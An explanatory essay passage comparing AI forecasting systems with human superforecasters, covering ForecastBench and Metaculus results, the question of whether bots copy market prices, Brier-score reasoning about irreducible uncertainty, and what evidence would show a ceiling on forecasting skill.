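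The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On this benchmark, machines went from below the ordinary public to about the level of the best people in roughly two years, while a similar improvement in chess took more than twenty.

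Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made theirs with little updating and mostly alone, although teams usually do better. The AI systems may also be copying market prices, which forecasters see on questions taken from prediction markets. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost exactly.

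Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated what copying would achieve. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. These were the scores on market questions in August:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
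| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the price, including those from Cassi and the superforecasters. The one-point difference between those two therefore means very little. About half of these questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for anyone to improve on it.

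The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, with new human forecasts each time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with those of the ten best bots, which can't see what the professionals said. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores:

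| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that either team was better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. But its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

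Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though by a much smaller margin than in 2025. Machines have roughly matched expert forecasters on short-range questions, and nobody has shown that they are better. They are clearly cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

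### How much of the future can anyone know?

The bots may have stopped near the human level because they have only just got there, or because hardly anyone could do better. A little algebra shows why the second explanation is plausible. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, an event has probability p, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

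Nobody can reduce the first part, which comes from chance. If p is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, while a perfect forecaster would get 0.21. The error of ten percentage points adds very little compared with chance, so even a superintelligence would barely beat this forecaster on such questions.

But p depends on what a forecaster can find out. Someone who reads more sources or notices a better clue may move from 70% to 95%, which cuts the unavoidable part from 0.21 to about 0.05. Weather forecasters once struggled to forecast more than a day or two ahead, and now the limit is about 15 days, after which chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts random. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, so there was plenty of room above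 at least the ordinary human level.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI forecasters aren't close to the limit of their ability. One of the company's agents read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. Yet agents still fail to open some ordinary web pages, which should be easy to fix. If they already match professionals despite such problems, they will probably surpass them once developers fix the problems.

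Other kinds of forecast may be harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has properly tested them on forecasts decades ahead, because checking the results would take decades. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, so AI systems that match the best human forecasters can also share their mistakes.

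### What would show a ceiling

To show that a task itself has a ceiling, researchers would want to see several quite different systems stop at the same level and stay there even with more computing power and better information. A pause in progress wouldn't be enough, because the method may be the limit. Go programs stayed far below professional players for decades until programmers found a better method.

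| Kind of work | Would suggest a ceiling near the human level | Would suggest there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Stronger systems, with better information, settle on nearly the same probabilities as professionals and score no better | AI systems beat fresh teams of professionals by a growing margin |
| Drug research | Drugs that AI picks fail in trials as often as those people pick | They fail much less often |
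| Designing AI | With the same chips, each generation of AI adds less to the next | Each generation adds as much as the last, or more |

Small leads will be hard to detect. In the spring contest, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 13 times as many questions (3.6²), or roughly 1,300. At the present rate of about a hundred questions a season, a one-point lead for the machines could go unproved for years, while a lead as large as the professionals had in 2025 would show up in a single season.
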